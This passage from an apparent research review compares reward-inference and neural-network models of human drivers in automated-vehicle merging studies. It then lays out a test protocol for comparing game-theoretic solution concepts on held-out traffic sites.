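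Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared the two approaches directly, but with simulated people. An automated car approaches two trucks from behind and does best by merging in front of a human driver, who will make room. One version of the car inferred the human's reward and assumed that the human knew the car's plan and responded optimally. The other used a neural network to predict the human's actions.

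When the simulated human fitted the assumptions, the reward-based car merged in front from the start. The neural network was trained only on encounters in which the car affected the human slightly, and the car using it kept waiting for the human to pass. The network matched the reward-based car only after the researchers supplied examples of the best possible merge, and it needed about ten times as much data.

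Swamy and colleagues then tested both cars with humans who differed from the one in training. Some had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and some tried to stay in front of the automated car. The reward-based car generally did better, but this was partly luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive drivers would slow down, so it merged. Merging was the better choice, but the car's planner didn't look far enough ahead to choose it without that mistake.

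They expected neural networks to do better in general given enough data of the right kind. Current traffic models have far more data than theirs did, so the 2019 result may not hold today. But neither Cornelisse and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their policies with one based on inferred rewards, so we can't tell from their results whether such rewards would have helped.

Inferring a reward also doesn't guarantee success with a new partner. In a simulated navigation task by Mao and colleagues, a robot that had learned a person's reward from fixed demonstrations scored −101. A robot that kept revising its estimate while interacting with the person scored −21, close to the −20 achieved with the true rewards. The researchers tested this method in four artificial environments, none of which used driving data.

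### A test protocol

To find out whether one solution concept yields better rewards than another, researchers need to vary the concept and keep everything else the same. The comparison of 25 models at a Waterloo intersection did some of this, but with reward weights set by hand. A fuller test could go as follows:

1. Collect recordings from many merges and intersections, and set aside whole sites for testing. A thousand encounters at one merge share the same layout and customs, so they say little about other merges. With ten test sites, a model that is no better than its rival has only about a 1% chance of winning at nine or more.
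2. Fix the features, candidate trajectories, discount factor and planning horizon. The features should include time to collision, and the horizon should be several seconds.
3. Relearn the reward weights under each concept: fixed paths for other cars, leader and follower roles, Nash equilibrium with errors, quantal response equilibrium, and quantal level-k up to at least level 2. Correlated equilibrium and safety thresholds could be added where the data allow. Include a control model with an extra setting for each driver that has nothing to do with reasoning.
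4. Freeze the weights and predict each test encounter from its opening moments. No model may use the other car's later path, or a reasoning level inferred from it.
5. Score the manoeuvres first, then the speeds and gaps, and also the probability that each model gave to what happened. For comparison, include an imitation model trained on the same recordings and a self-play policy with a hand-set reward.

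The same frozen models could then predict how people in a driving simulator respond to a car that brakes for no reason or does not take its right of way. Researchers could also use the weights learned under one solution concept in a model based on another. If weights learned under quantal response equilibrium also improve a level-k model's predictions at new sites, they probably reflect something drivers want. Weights that help only the model that produced them may just be compensating for its errors.
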